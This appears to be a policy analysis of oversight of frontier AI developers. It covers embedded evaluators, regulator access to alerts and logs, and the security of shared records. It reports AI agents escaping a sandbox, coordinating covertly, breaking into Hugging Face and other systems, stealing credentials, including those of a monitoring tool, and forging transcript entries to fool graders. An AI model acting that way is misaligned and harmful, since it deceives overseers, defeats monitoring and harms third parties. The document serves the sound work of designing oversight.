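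According to Reuters, customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, although it can require narrow redactions. As recently as September, Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5, with METR approving the final text, according to Tom's Guide.

Anthropic is building three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR is the only one in the top tier. Evaluators in the bottom tier do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. They include SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require redactions, but the evaluators may challenge them in public.

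Anthropic named Accenture its first embedded evaluator in September, before it announced METR's access. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads that work. By mid-October the arrangement was still at an early stage, and Accenture had less access and weaker publication rights than METR. The terms for embedded evaluators can therefore differ considerably even at one company.

### What longer and deeper access added

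The Hugging Face investigation provides the clearest evidence on length of access because METR recorded what each visit contributed. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. Afterwards, METR sent OpenAI a private report with questions about how the company had assembled the datasets. The investigators returned on 5 and 6 August to resolve these questions and run more experiments. In their second report, they said the data was incomplete, so they came back on 15 and 16 August and OpenAI gave them a fuller set of transcripts.

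The investigators also corrected a mistake on the last visit. They had thought a recurring term in the agents' messages referred to a phase of a project, but it was the name of an agent, usually one of the main organisers. If the work had ended after two days, METR would have published from a narrower set of transcripts and might have misread part of how the agents organised themselves.

These gains required both an audit that could be reopened when the auditors found data missing and a company willing to supply it, but not standing access. A regulator could get much the same benefit from the power to make follow-up requests, which the European Commission already has under Article 91.

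Even with more days, three people could not have read all 1,300 transcripts, each of which was extremely long. Over six days on the premises, each person would have had to read about 72 a day. METR therefore delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. It estimates that it used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, which also raised METR's usage limits so that METR could process the data quickly. A regulator investigating a similar incident would need its own computing budget or would have to accept computing help from the company under investigation.

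Deeper access let METR learn more about the pace of Anthropic's research. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR also read a private version of the document, in which Anthropic was less certain than it had sounded in public. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

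The public has seen less of what the October arrangement produced. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it had announced three weeks earlier. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

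Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the Hugging Face investigation for METR, had argued against this kind of outcome in September. Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) said that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might escape human control, and that standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on an evaluator's private judgement. The November assessment supports her first point. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also uncertain about it.

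Redactions should hurt a regulator less than they hurt an evaluator. METR's influence comes mainly from publication, so evidence it can't publish has much less effect. A regulator could keep the same evidence confidential and still order a change, though outsiders would find it harder to judge whether the order was sensible.

### OpenAI's assessors since November

In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* are narrower than that. They cover Apollo Research; METR; Transluce, which studies how AI systems behave; and Goodfire, which studies how models work internally.

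METR's first task covers a single training run, OpenAI's largest to use reinforcement learning (training a model through rewards). METR can sample saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run, and set its own priorities within it. According to thezvi, OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader survey of misaligned behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

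A developer can open its files to assessors but restrict whom they talk to, as OpenAI does in its agreement with Apollo. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo may speak only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, although it can suggest names. If Apollo found something like the March alert and wanted to ask the engineer why they had closed it, it would need OpenAI's permission unless the engineer was already authorised. The engineer might have explained the decision to a colleague on Slack, the workplace messaging service, but Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that no assessor can read OpenAI's Slack.

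Apollo Research cannot publish what an OpenAI employee says in an authorised conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may, however, disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) treats the right to explain such limits publicly as essential to the deal. OpenAI can withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical feasibility reasons, but it has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable.

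In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replies to its critics that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. That is reasonable for a pilot, but it doesn't answer thezvi's objection that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which is one of the main things a regulator would want to know.

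### Are there enough evaluators, and are they independent?

Six people may be too few for a company of Anthropic's size. In comments published by Global Security Mag, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued that people given an employee's access also have as many documents to read as an employee does. The METR team would have to keep up with these documents while designing its own tests, so some would go unread. Krell added that Anthropic's comparison with bank inspectors weakens its case, since large banks have whole teams of inspectors.

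The OCC had 65 examiners at JPMorgan and still missed the portfolio that mattered, so a large team isn't sufficient. A small team can also do well on a narrow question, as the two researchers in the monitoring pilot did. But showing that a whole company has no other weaknesses is much harder than finding some, and six people can't credibly do it. In the same article, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, another firm in the business, welcomed METR's access as the kind of oversight people had been asking for. He may be right even if the team is too small.

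Another worry is that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors chosen and paid by the plants reported false results, and the same incentive could affect AI evaluators. In May, however, METR (2026) found that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company relied on a staff survey that had problems with its sample size and framing. The criticism evidently didn't end the relationship, since Anthropic gave METR much deeper access five months later. METR also takes no payment for these assessments. It raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August, according to its list of updates.

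METR depends on the companies' cooperation, and its reports describe how this affects its work. The Frontier Risk Report says the need for good working relationships influenced the offer of a silent exit and METR's choice of which redactions to contest. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. At OpenAI, the investigators worried that their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This concern affected how they drafted and edited their report and negotiated redactions.

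METR stands by its conclusions in both reports, and nothing in them suggests that it hid a serious finding. It also disclosed the compromises it made, which makes the problem easier to see. But many small decisions in a company's favour can still make the company look better than it is.

Commercial ties are a more familiar conflict of interest. A group of evaluators published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. Accenture seems to fail that test, because Anthropic pays it directly for the evaluation and the two companies have also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Accenture has many other clients, so it is unlikely to depend on Anthropic for survival, but it has an obvious reason to keep a business partner happy.

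Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for funding evaluators, and it is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. It also says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Goodfire is another difficult case. According to thezvi, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Thezvi thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work. The main audience for its findings will be OpenAI's researchers, so the assessment can make models safer without giving the public an independent check.

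Even an evaluator with no commercial ties may lack privacy from the company. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outsiders can't fully trust an evaluation if the evaluators have too little privacy. A developer that issues the laptop may be able to see which files its user opens, and an escort can see which questions interest a visitor. METR does not accuse either company of exploiting this in its reports, but the Texas company that allegedly timed its emissions to the state's air readings illustrates the risk. The European Commission's right to have logging switched off during an evaluation would give its officials protection that an invited evaluator has to negotiate.

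### Why invited access is weak evidence about regulators

A developer that invites evaluators is likely to differ from one that a regulator would have to compel. It may have better records, fewer problems, or more to gain from appearing open. The Frontier Risk Report made this difference harder to assess because it let companies withdraw without disclosure, so one that disliked what METR was finding could have left without readers knowing. Success with willing companies is therefore weak evidence of what would happen at a reluctant one.

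Consent also affects which questions evaluators ask. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Apollo has an interest in the terms because it wants to do more of this work, but its complaint matches the experience of people inside OpenAI. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher who recently left the company, said he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and scope after Altman had promised employee-like access. A regulator with a clear statutory right would have less to negotiate, although it might have to defend that right in court.

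California is suing OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. No court has tested that claim yet. But the lawsuit lets the state ask a judge to order OpenAI to produce relevant records about all 80 incidents, whereas METR's investigation covered one incident within dates that OpenAI had chosen.

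Compulsory access could reveal less than voluntary access, although the evidence above suggests that it would reveal more. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues. Staff would probably be more guarded with an official whose agency could fine the company, and lawyers might sit in on the conversation. OpenAI volunteered a larger set of transcripts when METR said that its data was incomplete, while a company under investigation might supply only what the request specified. A regulator also can't easily compel engineers to mention things that nobody thought to ask about, even though it can punish false answers.

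The evaluators may be hard to replace. METR and Redwood sent specialists who already knew how agents behave and how to search their transcripts, and few public bodies have such people. If a regulator with the same access found less, its staff's inexperience might explain that better than the terms of access. But a regulator could require a company to prove that it had fixed a weakness, which METR and Redwood could not do after the monitoring pilot.

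The European Commission could provide a better test by using its evaluation powers at Anthropic or OpenAI. Invited evaluators have already studied both companies, so Commission officials could compare the records they obtained by law with those the company had chosen to show those evaluators.

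## Would standing access have caught the 2026 AI incidents sooner?

A regulator with standing access to OpenAI's alerts and incident tickets could have learned that the company's agents were escaping their test environment two weeks before they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and possibly more than six weeks before. A reporting duty or a triggered request would probably have informed the regulator too late, and an annual audit would have revealed the escapes in time only by luck. But OpenAI's staff had the same information and misjudged it, and no regulator then had a clear power to stop the test, so earlier knowledge might not have prevented the attack.

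### What OpenAI's records showed

The attack began in an internal test called ExploitGym, which measures how well models can hack. The agents taking the test should have had no contact with one another or the internet. OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research model that only a few of its staff used and that it never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, also took part. The dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report on the incident.

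| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew, and what they decided |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training leave messages for one another on an internal software service | OpenAI mentions nobody who noticed at the time |
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission | An internal team sees this and some of the messages |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about agents probing the internal network | On-call staff trace the activity to the test, find the agents' message board and advise that the run need not stop |
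| 4–5 July | The software service fails, and monitoring raises another alert | Responders find an administrator-level compromise, take the service offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | OpenAI has rebuilt the service with new restrictions |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI has not noticed |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the break-in affected its own data |
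| 19 July | An alert points to unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Responders begin stopping the tests five and a half hours later |
| 20–21 July | Recovered credentials link the agents to the break-in | OpenAI tells Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July |

Nobody at OpenAI seems to have put these observations together in time. On-call staff found the message board on 27 June. OpenAI says that eight days later, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know the board existed or see why the agents' messages mattered. OpenAI does not explain what the internal team did with its observations from May.

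### When each arrangement could have revealed the problem

Suppose that each of four arrangements had been in force all year, with a regulator competent to use it.

| Arrangement | Earliest date the regulator could have known | What someone had to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Annual audit | Late May, if the auditors happened to be there | That a little-used research model belonged in the audit, and that messages between isolated agents were a warning |
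| Incident-reporting duty | 10 July, if OpenAI had to report the 5 July compromise within five days; otherwise about 25 July | OpenAI had to recognise the event as reportable |
| Request after Hugging Face's disclosure | Between 17 and 20 July | That the unnamed attacker might be a developer's own agents |
| Standing access to alerts and tickets | 27 June, or late May if the internal team filed a ticket | That the on-call staff were wrong to let the run continue |

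An audit on a random date would have had about a 13% chance of falling in the 46 days between the late-May sighting and the attack. If auditors present in that period had an 80% chance of recognising the problem, a randomly timed audit would have had about a 10% chance of finding it before the attack. Unlike an official reading alerts, auditors could have interviewed the team that saw the agents reach the internet. An audit in March would have found nothing, and by the autumn OpenAI had published its own account.

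Under a reporting duty, the regulator depends on the company's staff to recognise an incident. On-call staff who saw no need to stop the run would have been very unlikely to report it to a government. They had more reason to report the compromise on 5 July. Under a deadline like the EU Code's five days for serious cybersecurity breaches, the regulator would have had that report by 10 July, a day before the attack. If OpenAI had treated only the break-in at Hugging Face as reportable, the five days would have started on 20 July and ended after the public knew.

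KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concludes that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack, because nobody died or was injured and the law excludes this kind of safety test. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply, since OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not to provoke the models into subverting its controls. Even if the law had required a report, OpenAI would have had 15 days to file it. Constantin (2026) adds in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the research model that carried out most of the attack.

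Hugging Face's announcement gave regulators a reason to ask questions, but it did not name OpenAI. Hugging Face said that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole break-in (Metz, *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*). Its co-founder Clement Delangue later said that the company had suspected a frontier lab (Gokmen, 2026, *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing, carried out cyberattack*). A regulator that called Hugging Face on 16 July might have heard this suspicion and asked the few frontier developers to check their own agents the next day.

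That request would have come four days too late to help Hugging Face. But on 19 July, OpenAI's agents broke further into the company's own systems and read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets. If the request had prompted OpenAI to search its records on 17 July, the company might have stopped the tests before then.

Real requests came much later. Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena on 24 August (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), nearly five weeks after OpenAI's disclosure and in the same week as the European Commission's first requests. California issued a subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). When the state sued on 16 November, its attorney general said the full extent of the problem was still unknown because OpenAI had not answered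 detailed questions. OpenAI disputes this, saying it was transparent and responded to the office's requests, according to TRT Haber's *California, Hugging Face saldırısı nedeniyle OpenAI'a dava açtı*.

California's inquiry seems to have produced information that no outside evaluator had published. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the lawsuit's figure of 80 incidents came from OpenAI, which told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. A request can therefore reveal a pattern that an investigation of one incident would miss, but this one did so months after the harm.

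Standing access would have given the regulator the most time. The June alert came on a Saturday, and the July alert on the Sunday of the Independence Day weekend. Officials who read alerts only during office hours would have seen the June alert on Monday 29 June, twelve days before the attack, and the July alert on Monday 6 July, the day before OpenAI restarted its tests.

Officials with standing access would probably have had their best chance on 6 July. By then they would have had two tickets, eight days apart, about agents misusing the same service. Even without understanding how the agents had done it, an official could have asked why OpenAI was about to restart the tests. Acting on the June alert alone would have required more expertise, because the official would have had to overrule staff who had investigated it.

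The late-May date is less certain. If the internal team used a chat channel to discuss what it saw and never filed a ticket, a regulator with access only to alerts and tickets would not have seen the discussion.

### Would officials have understood the alerts and acted?

Anyone who picks out these two alerts today already knows what happened next. On 27 June, a reader would have known that agents taking a hacking test had behaved like hackers, which doesn't sound alarming. OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation, so officials would have had no earlier case to compare it with.

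Specialists had some warning, though. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED that the job had focused partly on what happens when models become good enough to cheat their way through the infrastructure they use. Anthropic had also reported that an early version of its Mythos model escaped from an isolated computer when a researcher challenged it to, and then gained broad internet access. A regulator whose staff followed such reports would have had reason to take the June alert seriously.

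Raw logs would have been nearly useless for finding the problem in time because there were so many records. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. METR's copy of the main message store contained about 20 million files and directories, about 1.2 million of which were the agents' messages and shared files. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process).

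There are far fewer alerts, but a regulator could easily have missed these too. OpenAI describes only two before the attack. By the earlier detection formula, officials who examined 2% of alerts and recognised half of the important ones they saw would have had about a 2% chance of catching the problem. Screening software that raised that share to 20% would have increased the chance to 19%. Reading every ticket in which staff had taken a system offline would have been more sensible, since those must be much rarer and one of them described the 5 July compromise.

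The most serious objection is that the on-call staff advised against stopping even after they found the message board on 27 June and saw that agents were using the service to move around the network. They knew the systems far better than officials would have. If a regulator had called, the staff could have given the same explanation for continuing, and officials might have accepted it, as the inspectors at Davis-Besse accepted the plant's explanation.

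A regulator would have had some advantages, since it had no interest in finishing the test on schedule and could have read the June and July tickets together. But better procedures inside OpenAI could provide much of the same benefit. The company now expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring of chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, though it made this estimate after learning what to look for. A regulator could require developers to pause tests in the same way without reading any alerts itself.

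Officials who recognised the danger would also have needed a way to stop it. The European Commission could not enforce the AI Act until 2 August, and an official has said it will not apply the rules during testing. An order to keep OpenAI's model off the market would not have helped, because the company never planned to sell it. California would probably have had to persuade the company or go to court.

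Even a regulator with full powers would have had very little time to act once the attack began. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator-level control across several of them. OpenAI itself took five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests after the 19 July alert. The realistic opportunity to intervene was between 27 June and 10 July, when a temporary order to pause one test would have done OpenAI little harm even if the alert had turned out to be harmless.

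### Can a regulator trust the logs?

The comparison so far has assumed that OpenAI's records were accurate. METR, the invited evaluator, found false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined. In one, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST". All the alterations METR found were small, obvious tests like this one. When agents explained the alterations, they said they wanted to fool the program they thought would score their work, and none mentioned fooling people.

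The true number is probably higher, because METR's software missed some alterations, including one by the agent that had started the message board. A more careful forgery would be harder to spot. Most transcripts also lacked small parts of what the agent had done. OpenAI copied the message records on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights that might have let them delete or change entries. METR thinks the agents probably didn't alter much, but can't rule it out.

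OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately read. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless those logs differ from the transcripts OpenAI gave METR.

Using AI to read the records introduced further errors. METR's AI readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent-looking description, and the AI reader did not make clear that this was deceptive. Another AI reader invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR did not catch the model lying, but isn't confident that it would have noticed.

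A regulator that screens logs with AI should therefore not rely on a model from the developer it is checking. It could also add known examples of misconduct to the logs and measure how many the model finds.

To stop anyone from changing a log entry later, the developer can copy it immediately to a store that neither its agents nor its staff can edit. Someone outside the company should hold this copy, because an intruder with administrator rights may be able to reach anything the company's own administrators can. Constantin notes that the secrets OpenAI's agents read on 19 July included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

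Either a regulator or a private custodian could hold the copy. If the contents are too sensitive to leave the company, the developer could instead send a cryptographic hash of each day's logs, a short code calculated from the text that would change if even one character did. The regulator could not read the logs from the code, but auditors who received the logs months later could use it to check that nobody had altered them.

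An independent copy of METR's 96 transcripts would have preserved the false entries, because they were false from the start. To catch such forgeries, a regulator needs a second record that the agent cannot reach, such as a network log from outside the agent's machine. If the transcript shows an agent waiting while the network log shows it sending data, one of them must be wrong.

Standing access gives some protection against later changes to records, because officials can save a ticket on the day staff write it. A regulator that had saved the 27 June ticket would have had a copy that the agents could not have edited in July. An annual auditor has to work with whatever records remain at the time of the audit.

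### The breaches at Anthropic and in Australia

Standing access to alerts and tickets is much more useful when company staff have already noticed warning signs, as OpenAI's did weeks before the attack. Anthropic's breaches of three organisations dated back to April, and the company disclosed them on 30 July. If its monitoring raised an alert at the time, a regulator with standing access could have known in April. Otherwise, officials would have had to search the transcripts of tests that nobody had flagged. A thorough audit in May or June could have done that just as well, if Anthropic had kept the transcripts and the audit covered tests.

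A triggered request could also have found breaches of this kind. OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July gave regulators good reason to ask every other developer whether its agents had escaped from a test. Asking Anthropic would have revealed its breaches about a week sooner at most, but other companies had disclosed nothing. KQED pointed out that month that silence from Google DeepMind and Meta did not mean they had had no incidents. By November, TRT Haber had reported that both Google and Meta had disclosed similar attacks by their own models.

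In the Australian case, the victim was a foreign government. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, according to International Business Times UK. The access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, also happened in June. The Australian government did not receive a report until 10 September, at least ten weeks later and seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

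A Californian or European regulator with standing access might have read a relevant alert in June, if there was one. Australia would have benefited only if that regulator had understood whose system the agents had entered and had been free to pass on what it read. Confidentiality rules for standing access would therefore need an exception that lets officials warn victims, including those abroad.

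Victims can also discover an incident before the developer does. Without access to OpenAI's records, Hugging Face detected the break-in and cut the agents off on 13 July, a week before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. If Hugging Face had been required to report a suspected AI attack immediately, a regulator could have started asking developers about it three days before the public announcement.

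## Does letting a regulator in make a developer less secure?

Giving a regulator access to a developer's safety records gives attackers another way to reach those records. The added risk depends more on where the regulator keeps what it reads than on how long its access lasts. Officials who read alerts every day on the developer's own systems may expose less than auditors who visit once and take thousands of documents back to their office. The best evidence comes from American banking, where intruders read a regulator's email for about 21 months.

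### What an attacker could use

Some safety records would help someone steal a model, misuse one or break into the company. Many would not.

| Record | What an attacker would gain | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The model itself, which the attacker could run without the developer's safeguards | Until equally capable models are freely available |
| Unpatched weaknesses | A way into the developer's systems | Until the developer fixes them |
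| Transcripts of dangerous-capability tests | Possibly a working cyberattack or instructions for a weapon | Often years |
| Details of safeguards | Ways to avoid filters and monitoring | Until the developer changes the safeguards |
| Release memos, staff complaints, tickets for faults since fixed | Usually little | Varies |

A regulator doesn't need a model's weights to read incident tickets. It may need the model's score on a test of dangerous capabilities, but the score is much less sensitive than the transcript. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn about evaluators who can retrain a model and examine its safety classifiers (the programs that screen its inputs and outputs), because these evaluators learn ways around the safeguards that would help an adversary if they leaked. Officials who read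 alerts learn some of this too, because an intruder who knows the rules that trigger an alert can avoid triggering one.

Even a routine record can contain dangerous information. The March alert includes the command the agent ran, which may include the other team's password. Anyone who copied the alert at 2:01 could use the password until the developer changed it. Software can mask passwords before outsiders see a log, though it will miss some. Auditors who arrive in September would probably find a password that no longer works and weaknesses that the developer has since fixed. That delay is a good security argument for audits, but it also means they find failures late.

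### Three ways records can leak

An attacker can steal an official's account, for instance by tricking the official into typing a password on a fake login page. Standing access gives the attacker more chances to do this than audit access does. Twenty officials with accounts all year add up to 7,300 account-days, compared with 300 for a 30-day audit by ten people. But if 1,000 of the developer's own staff can read the same alerts, there are already 365,000 account-days, and the officials add only 2%. The officials would add more than 2% to the risk if their accounts were easier to steal than the staff's.

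An official could also leak records deliberately, for money or under threat. Better passwords don't stop someone who is allowed to read the file, and standing access gives them longer to look for something worth taking. Regulators don't always limit access well. SIFMA (2025), a trade group for financial firms, cites an inspector general's finding that the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau lacked controls on who could see confidential information about the firms it supervised. Officials may also take what they know to a rival when they change jobs, but that threatens the developer's business more than its security.

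Finally, an attacker can break into the regulator's own systems and steal copies of the records, which the regulator may still hold years after its access ended. Auditors with only a few weeks have a good reason to copy everything and read it later. Officials with standing access can go back to the originals, so they need fewer copies, although they may make them anyway.

Permanent access can expose less than a brief audit, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a regulator audits five developers a year, copies 5,000 documents from each and keeps them for five years. It ends up with 125,000 documents in one place, and an intruder could take them all in a night. Suppose instead that officials have standing access through a viewer that shows each of them at most 200 documents a day. An intruder with one stolen account would need 25 days to see 5,000 documents from one developer,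 and someone might notice in that time.

A regulator that kept no copies would find it harder to prove that someone had altered a record. For the most sensitive records, it could keep only the cryptographic hash described earlier.

### The breach at the bank regulator

An intruder got into the email system of the OCC, which supervises America's national banks, through a service account, meaning one that belongs to software rather than a person. The account had administrator powers, which let the intruder read staff emails and attachments. A letter from SIFMA and three other trade groups puts the number at about 148,000 emails from roughly May 2023. According to the OCC's (2025) letter to bank chief executives, Microsoft noticed the activity on 11 February 2025 and told the agency, which confirmed it and disabled the account.

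The OCC was slow to recognise how serious the breach was. In its first public notice, on 26 February, it reported "a limited number" of affected accounts and no sign of any effect on the financial sector (OCC, 2025). On 8 April it told Congress that the intruder had reached highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition. *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* (Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that some banks learned the extent of the breach from the press. Banks regularly send the OCC assessments of their own vulnerabilities, but a week after telling Congress, the agency still hadn't said whether the stolen emails included any, and nobody had publicly identified the intruder.

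JPMorgan and Bank of New York Mellon stopped sending the OCC information electronically. Citigroup, which was under an OCC order to fix earlier problems, kept sending it. The OCC said its on-site examiners could still see what they needed, so they could keep working without the electronic copies. David Weber, a former OCC enforcement lawyer, called the banks' decision a sign of a "fundamental breakdown" in the agency's authority to examine them. S&P Global mentioned paper and flash drives as alternatives, but these would have created more copies.

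The OCC had standing access to the largest banks, but the intruder took the material from the agency's email rather than through its connections to the banks. Investigators found no sign that the intruder had moved from email into the OCC's other systems. This supports the view that where the data is stored matters more than how long access lasts. The length of access still matters, though, because officials who supervise a bank all year write more emails about it than a team that visits for a month, and those emails can be revealing even if the bank's own documents never leave its servers.

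In July 2026 the three federal bank regulators changed how they handle banks' highly sensitive information. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue joint statement on handling of highly sensitive information* (2026) describes reading it on site instead of transferring it to the agencies, which would still have access "at all times during an examination". The law firm Orrick (2026) adds that examiners may read records directly from a bank's own systems or use redacted versions. Orrick's examples of highly sensitive information include network diagrams and detailed results of penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break into a bank's systems.

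The regulators also promised to tell banks about a serious breach within 72 hours. According to Orrick's summary, the 72 hours start only when an agency has good reason to believe a breach happened and has worked out which banks it affects. If so, the promise might not have helped much in 2025, when the OCC needed months to analyse the emails. An AI regulator could promise to warn every developer it supervises as soon as it confirms an intrusion, even if it doesn't yet know whose records the intruder read.

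*Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026), from the industry group SIFMA, goes further. It argues that banks should not share penetration-test results externally at all, and that regulators should accept spoken briefings about security wherever possible. SIFMA's members benefit when regulators see less, so its view of what is too dangerous to share deserves some suspicion. A regulator that hears only a briefing depends on the company's own description, as it does under a reporting duty, and could easily miss unpatched vulnerabilities like those at Equifax.

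### Lessons from METR and Anthropic

Attackers can also target invited evaluators. METR holds unpublished material from several developers, and METR (2026) described two security incidents from that spring. In March, a researcher with no access to sensitive material ran AI agents on a personal cloud server. A fault in the server's AI-written web application silently switched off the login check. An attacker asked one of the agents for the key it used to reach public AI models, then used the key for three weeks. The stolen usage was worth about $600,000, though METR had received the credits free. METR was slow to notice, partly because its own tests use so much computing and partly because it could not set a spending limit on that kind of key.

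In May, attackers who seemed to want money, and perhaps access to frontier models, searched METR's public systems for weaknesses. Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a way to query a database of unpublished test results. The database was supposed to cover only non-sensitive models, but it also contained some output from sensitive ones. METR took the service offline and restored it a few days later without spotting the bug, which an independent researcher later found and reported.

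METR found no evidence that anyone had read sensitive data in either incident. This is METR's own account, though an outside security firm checked the March findings. Separation limited the damage in March because the researcher had nothing more valuable to lose. It failed in May because someone had put data in the wrong place, and a regulator could make the same mistake.

METR had safeguards for confidential information. In February, METR (2026) had described sorting information into six levels and using codenames for unreleased models. Only the researchers evaluating a model can see its output. New staff practise answering awkward questions, and security alerts left unresolved for 12 hours go to someone more senior. A regulator could copy most of these measures fairly easily, but they would be harder to enforce in a large agency. The OCC, for example, has about 2,071 bank examiners, according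 to its *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026).

Developers limit their own employees' access for similar reasons. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a security drive that began in April and reduced the number of people and automated programs with standing access to systems containing model weights or customer data. Anthropic believed that its Mythos model would attract well-resourced attackers, and that its traditional controls could not handle so many AI agents working inside the company. Anthropic gives no figures for the accounts it removed, so this shows what one developer considers prudent but not how much its security improved.

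Anthropic gave METR employee-level access six months after that drive began. A developer can reduce standing access to its models while expanding standing access to its records, because reading risk assessments doesn't require an account on the system that holds the weights.

### Safeguards and what they cost the reader

Reading records on site keeps copies off the regulator's network, but it requires travel and fixed hours. An official in a locked room also can't easily get a specialist colleague's help with a strange log entry, and the inspectors at Davis-Besse needed that kind of help. Long stays may also make officials too friendly with the company's staff.

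A company device, such as a laptop that the developer issues and can wipe remotely, lets officials work away from the developer's offices without moving the records to the regulator's computers. But the developer may be able to see which files officials open, and officials can't install their own tools without permission. An official who supervises five developers might need five laptops and would have no simple way to compare the records on them.

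With a read-only view, the developer hosts the records and blocks copying, printing and downloading. SIFMA notes that such access can be persistent or temporary, so it suits both standing access and audits. A read-only view can't stop anyone from photographing the screen. Its main drawback is that officials can't analyse thousands of entries with their own software. Screening made a large difference in the earlier detection model, so the regulator would need to run its screening program inside the developer's systems.

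A developer can keep model weights and safety records on separate networks and give officials accounts only on the network with the records. This hardly limits officials who only need to read records. Officials who want to test whether a model would repeat what it did in a transcript need separate permission. They can usually run these tests through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, although Charnock and colleagues note that some detailed outputs can reveal a model's size and architecture.

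A model may also escape during testing, a risk that reading records does not carry. Anthropic's breaches of three organisations happened in a test environment run by another company, which had left internet access open by mistake. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

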